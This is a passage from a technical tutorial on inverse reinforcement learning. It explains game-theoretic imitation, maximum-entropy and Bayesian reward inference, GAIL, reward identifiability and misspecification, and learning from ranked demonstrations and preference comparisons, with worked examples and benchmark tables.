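If each player gives the best answer to the other's last move, the policy player can alternate between A and B forever and never choose D. Suppose the reward player starts with all the weight on speed, and the policy player answers with A. A is weak on comfort, so the reward player moves all the weight there, and the policy player answers with B. B is weak on speed, so the reward player moves the weight back to speed, and the policy player returns to A.

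Averaging the moves in this cycle doesn't help. An equal mixture of A and B scores 0.1 below the demonstrator on both features, whereas D scores 0.1 above. For the averages to be useful, at least one player has to take the whole history into account.

In fictitious play, which Syed's thesis describes, each player chooses the best response to the average of the other's past moves. If the reward player puts all the weight on speed in one round and all of it on comfort in another, the average reward is (0.5, 0.5), and the policy player's best response is D. Syed credits Robinson with the proof that both players' averages converge to optimal play, but the theorem gives no explicit rate of convergence.

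Multiplicative weights is a no-regret method. A player's regret is the difference between its average result and the result of the best single choice in hindsight. The cycling reward player lets the learner lead by 0.4 in every round, while any fixed weights would have kept the learner's average lead at −0.1, so the reward player's regret stays at 0.5. With multiplicative weights, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln k / T), where k is the number of reward features and T is the number of rounds.

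Syed's short proof that this is enough follows Freund and Schapire. Let w̄ be the average of the weights over T rounds, and suppose the policy player chose the best response in every round.

- Any policy's lead under w̄ is the average of its leads under the T sets of weights. The policy chosen in each round led by at least as much, so no policy's lead under w̄ exceeds the average lead achieved in play.
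- The average lead in play is at most the final mixture's lead under the least favourable weights, plus the reward player's regret.

Together, these steps give

best lead of any policy under w̄ ≤ worst lead of the final mixture + regret

The left side is at least v*, and the mixture's worst lead is at most v*. Both therefore differ from v* by at most the regret, so w̄ is a nearly optimal reward and the mixture is a nearly optimal policy. Letting the regret go to zero also proves that the order of moves doesn't matter.

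Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes the general method as pairing a slow, stable player with a fast one. The slow player chooses what works best over the whole history, and the fast player responds to the slow player's latest move.

### A game for each kind of access to the demonstrator

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by which player changes slowly while the other computes a best response. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning, the reward changes slowly and the policy player finds an optimal policy for each new reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the policy changes slowly and the reward player computes the best response.

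They also define three games, which differ in what the learner can do. In the table, T is the number of steps in a trip, and ε measures how far the learner is from solving its game.

| What the learner can do | What the reward player compares | Worst-case loss against the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Use recorded data only | Actions in the demonstrator's states | Order of εT² |
| Practise in the environment | Total reward over whole trips | Order of εT |
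| Practise and ask the demonstrator what to do | Actions in the learner's states | Order of εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from any single mistake. If some mistakes are unrecoverable, such as driving a car off a cliff, H is as large as T, and asking the demonstrator gives no better bound than using recorded data. Comparing whole trips gives the best bound but can require the exponential search that resets were designed to avoid.

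In all three games, the set of rewards includes the negative of every reward. The value of each game is therefore zero, as with Syed and Schapire's negated features, and the learner can at best match the demonstrator.

A toy task with a drone in a forest illustrates the benefit of letting an opponent choose what to compare. The demonstrator sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that requested corrections and fitted the average action flew into the first tree. The game version flew through the forest, using a comparison that let it concentrate on swerving in either direction. The researchers chose that comparison, so they supplied part of the solution.

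### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

The convergence proof requires strategies that can be averaged correctly, a slow player whose regret shrinks, and a fast player that finds the best response. Large neural networks can break each of these conditions. Averaging the parameters of a network that passes on the left and one that passes on the right does not produce a policy that chooses each side half the time. Storing every past network would restore the mixture but quickly becomes impractical. Gradient steps may also stop at a poor local optimum, because returns are not a concave function of the parameters. Junca and Leiva note that the problem solved in generative adversarial imitation learning is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, which limits what anyone can prove about it.

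A bonus for random behaviour avoids the need to store a mixture. Swamy and colleagues observe that without it, the best policy can change abruptly each time the reward changes, even when the average policy is close to a solution. With the bonus, the policy player has a single best policy that changes smoothly. Under their convexity assumptions, the exact solution of the modified game is within αT(ln|A| + ln|S|) of a solution to the original game, where α is the size of the bonus and |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. A larger bonus makes training steadier but moves the solution further from that of the original game.

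Recent theory improves the rates under similar restrictions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that gradient steps on a bounded, linear reward keep the reward player's total regret over K rounds to the order of √K. The policy player has a harder problem because it must learn while the rewards keep changing. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) adds penalties for both players and gives an average gap of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of demonstrations. That rate holds for the penalised game, with fixed penalties and limits on how complex the functions can be.

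*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also bounds the two players' errors separately and does not require the learned reward to match the true one. The policy can therefore have a faster rate even if the learned reward is as loosely determined as the one in the speed-and-comfort example.

Stability depends on tuning. Swamy and colleagues' neural-network method for recorded data needed small learning rates, large batches and penalties on both players. It learned to control a simulated cheetah in 50,000 steps and a four-legged "ant" in 100,000, but its performance could collapse if training continued. They recommend stopping when the policy's loss suddenly starts to swing after a long, steady fall, a check that needs no further interaction with the environment.

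## How does the method compare with other inverse reinforcement learning?

Several rewards can explain the same demonstrations. This method chooses the one that gives the demonstrator the largest lead over the best other policy, whereas maximum-entropy IRL chooses the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every reward, and other methods return all the rewards that are compatible with the demonstrations.

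| Approach | Assumption about the demonstrator | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | Optimal under some reward, apart from errors that slack absorbs | One reward, possibly tied or zero | Finding the best policy in every round |
| Maximum entropy | Chooses better behaviour with exponentially higher probability | One reward and a randomised policy | Finding the best randomised policy in every round |
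| Bayesian | A model of how rewards lead to choices, plus a prior over rewards | A probability for every reward | Computing those probabilities, which is hard in large problems |
| Feasible set | Exactly optimal, or exactly follows the maximum-entropy model | Every reward that fits | Someone must still choose a reward before using it |

### A rival with a bonus for randomness

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model real drivers, whose routes are noisy and imperfect. Ho and Ermon write it as the original max-min objective with one extra term:

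maximise over r { minimum over π of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) − H(π) ] }

H(π) is the entropy of the rival's choices, so the strongest rival now combines a high return with randomness. Suppose A, B, C and D from the speed-and-comfort example are the only possible behaviours, and a driver picks one before each trip, choosing behaviour i with probability pᵢ. The entropy is then −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if the driver always picks the same behaviour and log 4 ≈ 1.386 if they pick all four equally often.

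The strongest rival maximises w·μ(p) + H(p). Moving a little probability from behaviour j to behaviour i changes this total in proportion to (w·μᵢ − log pᵢ) − (w·μⱼ − log pⱼ). At the maximum no such move helps, so w·μᵢ − log pᵢ is the same for all four behaviours, and

pᵢ = exp(w·μᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·μᵢ)

Substituting these probabilities gives the rival a score of log Z, and the whole objective becomes

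maximise over w: w·μ_E − log Z

This is the average log probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's trips. Solving the max-min problem with an entropy bonus therefore means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, which is the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood. The slope of the objective is μ_E − μ(p), which is zero at the solution, so the model's feature expectations there equal the demonstrator's.

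Under the zero reward, the strongest rival picks all four behaviours equally often. Its feature expectations are (0.475, 0.475), the slope is (0.125, 0.125), and raising both weights improves the objective. Zero would be the solution only if the demonstrator also had feature expectations of (0.475, 0.475). For a demonstrator at (0.6, 0.6), the two weights are equal, and their common value x satisfies

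eˣ = 2e^(0.6x) + 4

which gives weights of about (2.6, 2.6). The objective rises from −1.386 at zero to −1.097. The model predicts D on 56 per cent of trips, A and B on 20 per cent each and C on 4 per cent.

D still beats the demonstrator under this reward, by 3.64 to 3.12. The maximum-entropy model attributes the shortfall to random choices, whereas the original objective allows no mistakes and so was left with only the zero reward. The two methods also fail in opposite cases. If D is unavailable, the demonstrator lies outside the hull of its rivals, where the worst-case margin works best. No mixture of A, B and C can match the demonstrator's features, so the maximum-entropy weights grow without limit. The same happens for a driver who always follows D, because no finite weights give D a probability of one. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this growth.

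Maximum entropy also has a worst-case guarantee, but for predictions instead of returns. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected log loss when an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. In the example, its expected loss is 1.097 whichever mixture with features (0.6, 0.6) is the true one. Abbeel and Ng's mixture, four parts D to one part C, has the same features but gives A a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the driver ever follows A.

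### Choosing actions without choosing luck

On a trip with many decisions, the entropy must count only the driver's own choices. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a sure route and a risky shortcut. Suppose the sure route has a return of 9, and the shortcut has a return of 10 half the time and −10 the other half. Suppose also that the model makes each trip's probability proportional to the chance of its outcome, given the route, times the exponential of its return. The lucky shortcut then has a weight of 0.5e¹⁰ and the sure route e⁹. The model predicts that the driver will take the shortcut on 58 per cent of trips, although its average return is zero, because it treats good luck as something the driver can choose.

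Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by applying the exponential rule to actions:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the equations of value iteration, with the maximum over actions replaced by a soft maximum. The driver now takes the shortcut about once in 8,100 trips. Each round of learning solves these equations, then moves the reward weights in the direction of the demonstrator's features minus the model's. Maximum margin planning (MMP) makes almost the same update, but instead of the model's features it subtracts those of the single plan that scores highest when the loss is added to the reward.

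The likelihood formula also works for neural-network rewards. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer applies to these rewards, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote in 2017, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that maximum entropy had mostly replaced the max-margin approach. The Google Maps results fit this, since the probabilistic methods predicted drivers' routes better than MMP did.

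### Keeping more than one reward

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each reward and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. Suppose we observe four trips, one following A, one B and two D, which average (0.6, 0.6). Under the maximum-entropy model with equal prior probabilities, weights of (2.6, 2.6) are about twice as probable as (3.6, 1.6). After twenty trips in the same proportions, they are about fifty times as probable. A method that returned only the best reward would return (2.6, 2.6) in both cases and wouldn't show that four trips are weak evidence.

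Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is difficult to compute because the posterior covers every possible reward, and each one requires solving the planning problem separately. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

Reporting the feasible set requires no prior. For a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model and takes every action with some probability, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set in closed form. Leaving out the time index, it is

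r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν is any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives one reward, and no other rewards fit.

In the earlier two-lane road example, suppose the driver steers right 90 per cent of the time in either lane and the discount factor is 0.9. Setting ν to zero gives a reward that depends only on the action, with steering right worth 2.20 more than steering left. Another choice of ν gives a reward that depends only on the lane, with the right lane worth 2.44 more than the left. Both rewards produce the same driving. If a fault later swaps the steering controls, the first reward leads the car into the left lane, while the second still leads it into the right.

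The set preserves this uncertainty, but a planner needs one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests penalising rewards that make unobserved state-action pairs look optimal, to remove some of the uninformative rewards that optimality alone allows.

### GAIL replaces the reward with a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) keeps the entropy bonus and adds a penalty ψ(c) on the cost function c, the reward with its sign reversed. Ho and Ermon proved that learning a cost this way and then finding the best policy for it gives the policy that minimises

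ψ*(ρ(π) − ρ(π_E)) − H(π)

Here ρ(π) records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and ψ* is the largest gain, net of the penalty, that the cost player can make from the difference in visits. The choice of penalty therefore determines how the method measures the distance between learner and demonstrator.

With no penalty on the cost function, the learner must visit each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator did. This fails with few recorded trips, because the learner would have to avoid every pair missing from the data. Another option is a penalty that is zero for weighted sums of features with limited weights and infinite for all other costs. This gives either Abbeel and Ng's problem or Syed and Schapire's, depending on how the weights are limited, with an entropy bonus added. These problems are easier to solve, but the learner can miss behaviour that the features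 don't describe.

GAIL allows any negative cost and sets the penalty to the average, over the demonstrator's state-action pairs, of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ)

With this penalty, the cost player's problem becomes a classification problem. A neural network called the discriminator estimates D(s,a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The best possible discriminator is

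D(s,a) = ρ(π)(s,a) / [ρ(π)(s,a) + ρ(π_E)(s,a)]

and the learner's cost is log D. If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the demonstrator, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If the demonstrator visits it three times as often, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39, so the learner goes there more. Apart from a constant, the cost player's gain is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits, a measure of difference that is zero only when they match. Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator and a limited step for the policy.

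Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, and it matched the demonstrator on a 3D humanoid with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent on the humanoid, though it needed less data than GAIL on a reaching task. Versions of the algorithm that used Abbeel and Ng's or Syed and Schapire's cost functions did well on simple tasks but did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the demonstrator from the true reward.

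GAIL's final discriminator may be useless as a reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's output D is one half at every state-action pair they visit, so the cost is the constant log ½. Nothing determines the cost at pairs that neither visits. Ho and Ermon set the entropy bonus to zero in every task but one, which removes the term that ruled out uninformative rewards in maximum-entropy IRL. Training usually stops before a perfect match, so the discriminator can retain some information about how the last learner differed from the demonstrator, but a new learner may make different mistakes. This is not a problem for GAIL's own purpose, which was to produce a policy directly.

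### Maximising likelihood without a game

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, studied methods that avoid the unstable contest between reward and policy. They showed that four of these methods, SQIL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL and ML-IRL, all maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, either openly or in a disguised form. Some add further penalties. The likelihood of a reward r is, apart from a constant,

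ℓ(r) = J(π_E, r) − E[V(s₀)]

where V is the soft value defined above. This is the max-min objective after solving the inner problem. It lets a method alternate one round of policy improvement with one reward step, instead of training a policy fully each time.

A reward step that is too large can still reduce the likelihood. Chen and colleagues' proposal, Trust Region Reward Optimization, limits the step. If π_old is the best policy for the current reward, they define a simpler objective, ℓ_old(r) = J(π_E, r) − J(π_old, r), with the entropy bonus included in the second term, and prove that

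ℓ(r_new) ≥ ℓ_old(r_new) − Cε

where ε is the largest change in reward at any state-action pair.

ℓ_old is the amount by which the demonstrator outscores the old policy under the new reward. If the policy optimisation is exact, increasing the right-hand side above its current value would guarantee a higher likelihood.

The constant C is so large that this guarantee is almost empty. Changing every reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), while C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The penalty therefore always exceeds the gain, so leaving the reward unchanged maximises the bound. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C is about a billion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large, and their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that adapts during training. The guarantee does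 not apply to PIRO, so the evidence for the algorithm is experimental.

The table gives average scores over five runs. Each method had one demonstrated trajectory per task, except for the pen task, where it had ten.

| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | ML-IRL | GAIL | HyPE | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 997 | 2,801 | 1,632 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 508 | 718 | 418 |
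| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 4,158 | 1,479 | 384 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,536 | 2,594 | 1,034 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 1,299 | 6,473 | 221 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −9 | −867 | 44 |

On the five locomotion tasks, PIRO scored 1 to 18 per cent higher than ML-IRL, whose scores were already close to the demonstrator's. Most of the advantage over GAIL on these tasks therefore comes from maximising likelihood rather than from the new step rule. The rule seems to matter more in the maze, where ML-IRL failed. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about as long as ML-IRL and far longer than GAIL's 3 to 14 seconds.

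GAIL scored far below the demonstrator on the humanoid task, although Ho and Ermon reported a perfect match. The two experiments used different data and amounts of training, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. Chen and colleagues also reused a reward learned in a simulated lunar lander after adding wind to the simulation. The new policy usually landed but sometimes failed, which is modest evidence that the reward is reusable.

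### What demonstrations cannot settle

None of these methods can distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the limits of this ambiguity in the maximum-entropy model. If the dynamics and discount factor are known, two rewards over states and actions that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by potential-based shaping, the cancelling bonuses and penalties described in the first section. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards can also differ at state-action pairs that the demonstrator never visits.

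More data doesn't help distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood is the same for all such rewards, and adds a normalisation that selects one. In Bayesian IRL, the data doesn't change the relative probabilities that the prior gives to two shaped versions of a reward.

The scale of the reward is ambiguous too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing the assumed amount of noise. In the example, doubling the entropy bonus changes the weights from (2.6, 2.6) to (5.2, 5.2) without changing the predictions. The paper also warns that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when episode length is controlled. If a trip ends on arrival, a bonus of one point per step rewards the driver for taking longer.

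A reward that depends on the next state can also be changed in another way without affecting how it ranks policies. Suppose a turn leads equally often to a green or a red light. Moving one point of reward from the green outcome to the red one doesn't change the turn's expected reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by a combination of such redistributions, shaping and positive rescaling.

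This gives maximum entropy an advantage over the worst-case margin. If its model of the demonstrator is correct, it determines the ranking of every policy in that environment, which we can't get from knowing only that a policy is optimal. In the example without D, the demonstrator is optimal whether speed or comfort has the larger weight, so we can't tell from its optimality whether A ranks above B. If a driver sometimes follows A and sometimes B, then under the maximum entropy model, how often they follow each shows which one the reward favours.

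### How rational is the demonstrator?

The advantage depends on the model being correct, and people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the method must learn the demonstrator's rationality as well as the reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Any reward is then consistent with any observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Watching the person in more environments can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but it may not resolve this one.

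A preference for simple explanations might seem to help. But three useless explanations are almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself:

- The person has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces this behaviour.
- The person gets one point for each action they actually take, and always maximises the immediate reward.
- The person loses one point for each such action, and always minimises the immediate reward.

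Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour the same and barely changes the length of the description. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a driver who likes speed and comfort and plans well from one who hates both and plans against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the method needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable planning or a plausible reward, and that these can't be learned from observing behaviour.

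The paper's formal result about sign reversal is hard to dispute, given a reasonable programming language for measuring length. The paper also conjectures, from qualitative arguments, that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the useless ones. It points out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so workable assumptions must exist, even if nobody has written them down.

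A designer could instead assume a planner that is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied which errors in that assumption still leave the learned reward with the correct optimal policies. If the designer assumes perfect optimality, no errors are safe. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal long-term value, still works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models work only when the sole error is in the noise level.

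None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor in general. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up one point now to get two points after five steps. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.8 will conclude that the later reward is worth at least 3.05 points. A robot that plans with that reward and the correct factor would wait ten steps for it, but the driver would not.

These theorems require exact agreement, so they don't distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error. They remove shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same length, and measure the distance that remains. Rescaling matters because rewards such as (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. By this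 measure, they find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested several models from behavioural psychology and found that the error in the reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more accurate. They also report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. We can trust a reward to reveal someone's real preferences, rather than just to imitate their behaviour, only as far as we trust the assumptions about how that person makes mistakes.

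## How does it compare with learning from preference comparisons?

People can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves, and learning from preference comparisons relies on this. A person watches two trips and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains the choices. We can write both demonstrations and comparisons as inequalities. We take a demonstration to mean that one policy is at least as good as all others, w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every π, and a comparison to mean that one trip is at least as good as one other.

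*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both demonstrations and preference comparisons as choices from a set of options. A person comparing trips chooses between the two on the screen, while a demonstrator chooses from a set that nobody writes down. That set can make a demonstration very informative, but a designer who guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward. In the speed-and-comfort example, the driver may lack the skill to drive like D. If the designer counts D among the driver's options anyway, the designer is left with the zero reward.

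Comparisons can also settle questions that demonstrations leave open. If A, B and C are the only rivals, for example, the demonstration doesn't show whether A is better than B. One comparison that favours A halves the range of directions in which the weights can point. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more possible weights than knowing the optimal policy does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adds that a comparison, unlike a demonstration, can involve trips with different starting points. Neither result means that a few comparisons are more informative than a demonstration, because a complete ranking already includes which policy is best.

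### Counting every pair instead of the closest rival

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers option i to option j as

P(i over j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the returns and m = Rᵢ − Rⱼ is the preference margin. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log P for the choice the person made, added up over all pairs. To apply it to a demonstration, we pair the demonstrator with each rival on a list and

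minimise over w: Σ over rivals π of log(1 + exp(−w·(μ_E − μ(π))))

| Rival | Margin at (1, 1) | Probability of preferring the demonstrator | Loss | Probability at (10, 10) | Loss at (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

A small increase in a pair's margin reduces its loss by 1 − P times that increase. Every rival therefore influences the weights, and those closest to the demonstrator, or ahead of it, have the most influence. C has about two thirds as much influence as A at (1, 1) and almost none at (10, 10). If the demonstrator beats every rival, only the closest rivals still matter as the weights grow, and minimising the loss becomes the same as maximising the worst-case margin.

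The weights (1, 1) and (10, 10) represent the same preferences under the worst-case objective, but they give different choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model. Someone with weights (1, 1) picks the demonstrator over A 55 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for (10, 10). The consistency of people's answers therefore determines the scale of the weights. If the answers are perfectly consistent with some reward, training needs a penalty on the size of the weights, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

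Even with D on the list, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives non-zero weights, about (4.4, 4.4), because D accounts for only one of the four pairs. But the weights now depend on how often each rival appears. If D appears six times and the others once each, the best weights are zero. With seven copies of D they become negative, and the reward penalises both speed and comfort.

### Learning from ranked trajectories

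If we have a ranking of several demonstrations, we don't need to assume that any of them is optimal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which cuts short clips from ranked trajectories and trains a neural-network reward on pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry loss. Learning the reward is ordinary classification, with no search for rival policies, and a standard solver then optimises the finished reward once. The zero reward gives every choice a probability of one half, so even one strict preference rules it out, because a reward that favours the preferred option fits better.

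For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took twelve trajectories from a partly trained agent and ranked them by true score. The best of three T-REX runs beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221 points against 32, but in Hero it scored zero against 13,235. In Q*bert it scored 32,346 against 800 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward predicted Q*bert scores poorly, so that result is weak evidence that T-REX learned the aim of the game. When paid workers ranked the trajectories instead, their rankings matched the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

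D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, creates the ranking without a person. It clones the demonstrator, replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again judged by the best of three runs. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), however, performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

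Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learner must outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return has to exceed

ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the truly optimal one. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 per state contributes 2 to this threshold. It is therefore easier to guarantee an improvement on a poor demonstrator than on a good one.

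### The ranking game

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations and rankings in a two-player game. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest return under the current reward. The reward player looks for a reward that agrees with a list of rankings, each placing one behaviour above another. Unlike Syed and Schapire's game, this one isn't zero-sum, because the players minimise different losses.

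Classical IRL and T-REX are both special cases of a game in which one player chooses a reward that fits a list of rankings and the other chooses a policy that maximises that reward. In classical IRL, the only ranking places the demonstrator above the learner's current policy, and the reward player maximises the gap between their returns. T-REX uses a fixed set of ranked trajectories and the Bradley–Terry loss. Because its rankings never change, each player moves only once.

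Sikchi and colleagues propose a different loss. For each ranking, it is

average of R(s,a)² over the worse behaviour + average of (R(s,a) − k)² over the better behaviour

This pulls the reward towards 0 on state-action pairs the worse behaviour visits and towards k on pairs the better one visits, so the designer sets the scale by choosing k. On pairs that both visit, the best reward is k times the better behaviour's share of the visits. For example, if the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the learner, the pair's reward is 0.75k. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the reward is k/2 on every pair they visit, which is as uninformative as GAIL's final discriminator. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that the method learns good policies but not robust, reusable rewards.

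Two other sources supply additional rankings. The first is interpolation between a worse trajectory and a better one, with intermediate targets assigned along the way, so a point halfway between them gets k/2. This makes the reward change smoothly, which helps the policy player improve in small steps. The second is a set of trajectories already ranked by a person or in an existing dataset.

When the demonstrator is ranked only against the learner, the gap between their true returns at the game's solution is at most

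[4R_E / (1 − γ)] × √( [(1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√ε_r] / k )

Here ε_π is the solver's error, ε_r measures the error in fitting the reward, and R_E and R_max are the largest values of the true and learned rewards. A larger k tightens the bound. Extra rankings can loosen it by shrinking the gap that the reward player achieves between demonstrator and learner, though good rankings may offset this by reducing ε_π. The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, k = 1 and a perfect solver, it rules out the largest possible gap only when ε_r is below 1/4,096.

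The main evidence is therefore experimental. Sikchi and colleagues gave each method a single demonstration that showed states but not actions. They tested two versions of the game, which differ in which player is the leader, meaning the one that changes slowly. The leader is the policy in one version, as in GAIL, and the reward in the other, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table shows average returns after two million steps, as a percentage of the demonstrator's. OPOLO and f-IRL are earlier methods that also learn from states alone.

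| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, states only | 81 | 14 | 84 | 20 | 4 |
| OPOLO | 90 | 89 | 79 | 93 | 25 |
| f-IRL | 97 | 96 | 101 | 71 | 78 |
| Ranking game, policy leads | 87 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Ranking game, reward leads | 99 | 101 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

The ranking game's clearest advantage is on the humanoid. On the three simplest robots, f-IRL does about as well. The policy-led version adapted faster when the researchers reversed the demonstrated direction of travel during training, while the reward-led version adapted faster when they instead made the robot heavier.

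Extra rankings mattered most in two manipulation tasks, opening a door and turning a pen with a robot hand. No method that learned from demonstrations alone could solve them, and T-REX did worse than the demonstrator. The ranking game solved both with the help of ten ranked trajectories. Those rankings came from the true reward, which a real labeller wouldn't have. However, the ranking game still solved the door task when 60 per cent of the preferences were noisy.

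### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use the two kinds of data in sequence. Their method, DemPref, starts by treating all weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. It then multiplies the probability of each w by

exp(β × w·Φ)

where Φ is the sum of the demonstrations' feature totals and β reflects how skilled the demonstrator is assumed to be. This favours weights that point in the same direction as Φ. It is cruder than maximum-entropy IRL, which also subtracts a log Z term for the available rivals. In the speed-and-comfort example, DemPref would favour equal weights whether or not D was available.

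DemPref then asks the user to compare trajectories and updates the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration followed by ten questions gave weights as accurate as those from 30, 35 and 20 questions with no demonstration. Three demonstrations did worse than one in the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

The original rule for choosing questions prefers those where both answers seem equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that showing the same trajectory twice is then a perfect question, although the answer reveals nothing. They replaced the rule with one that maximises

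the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

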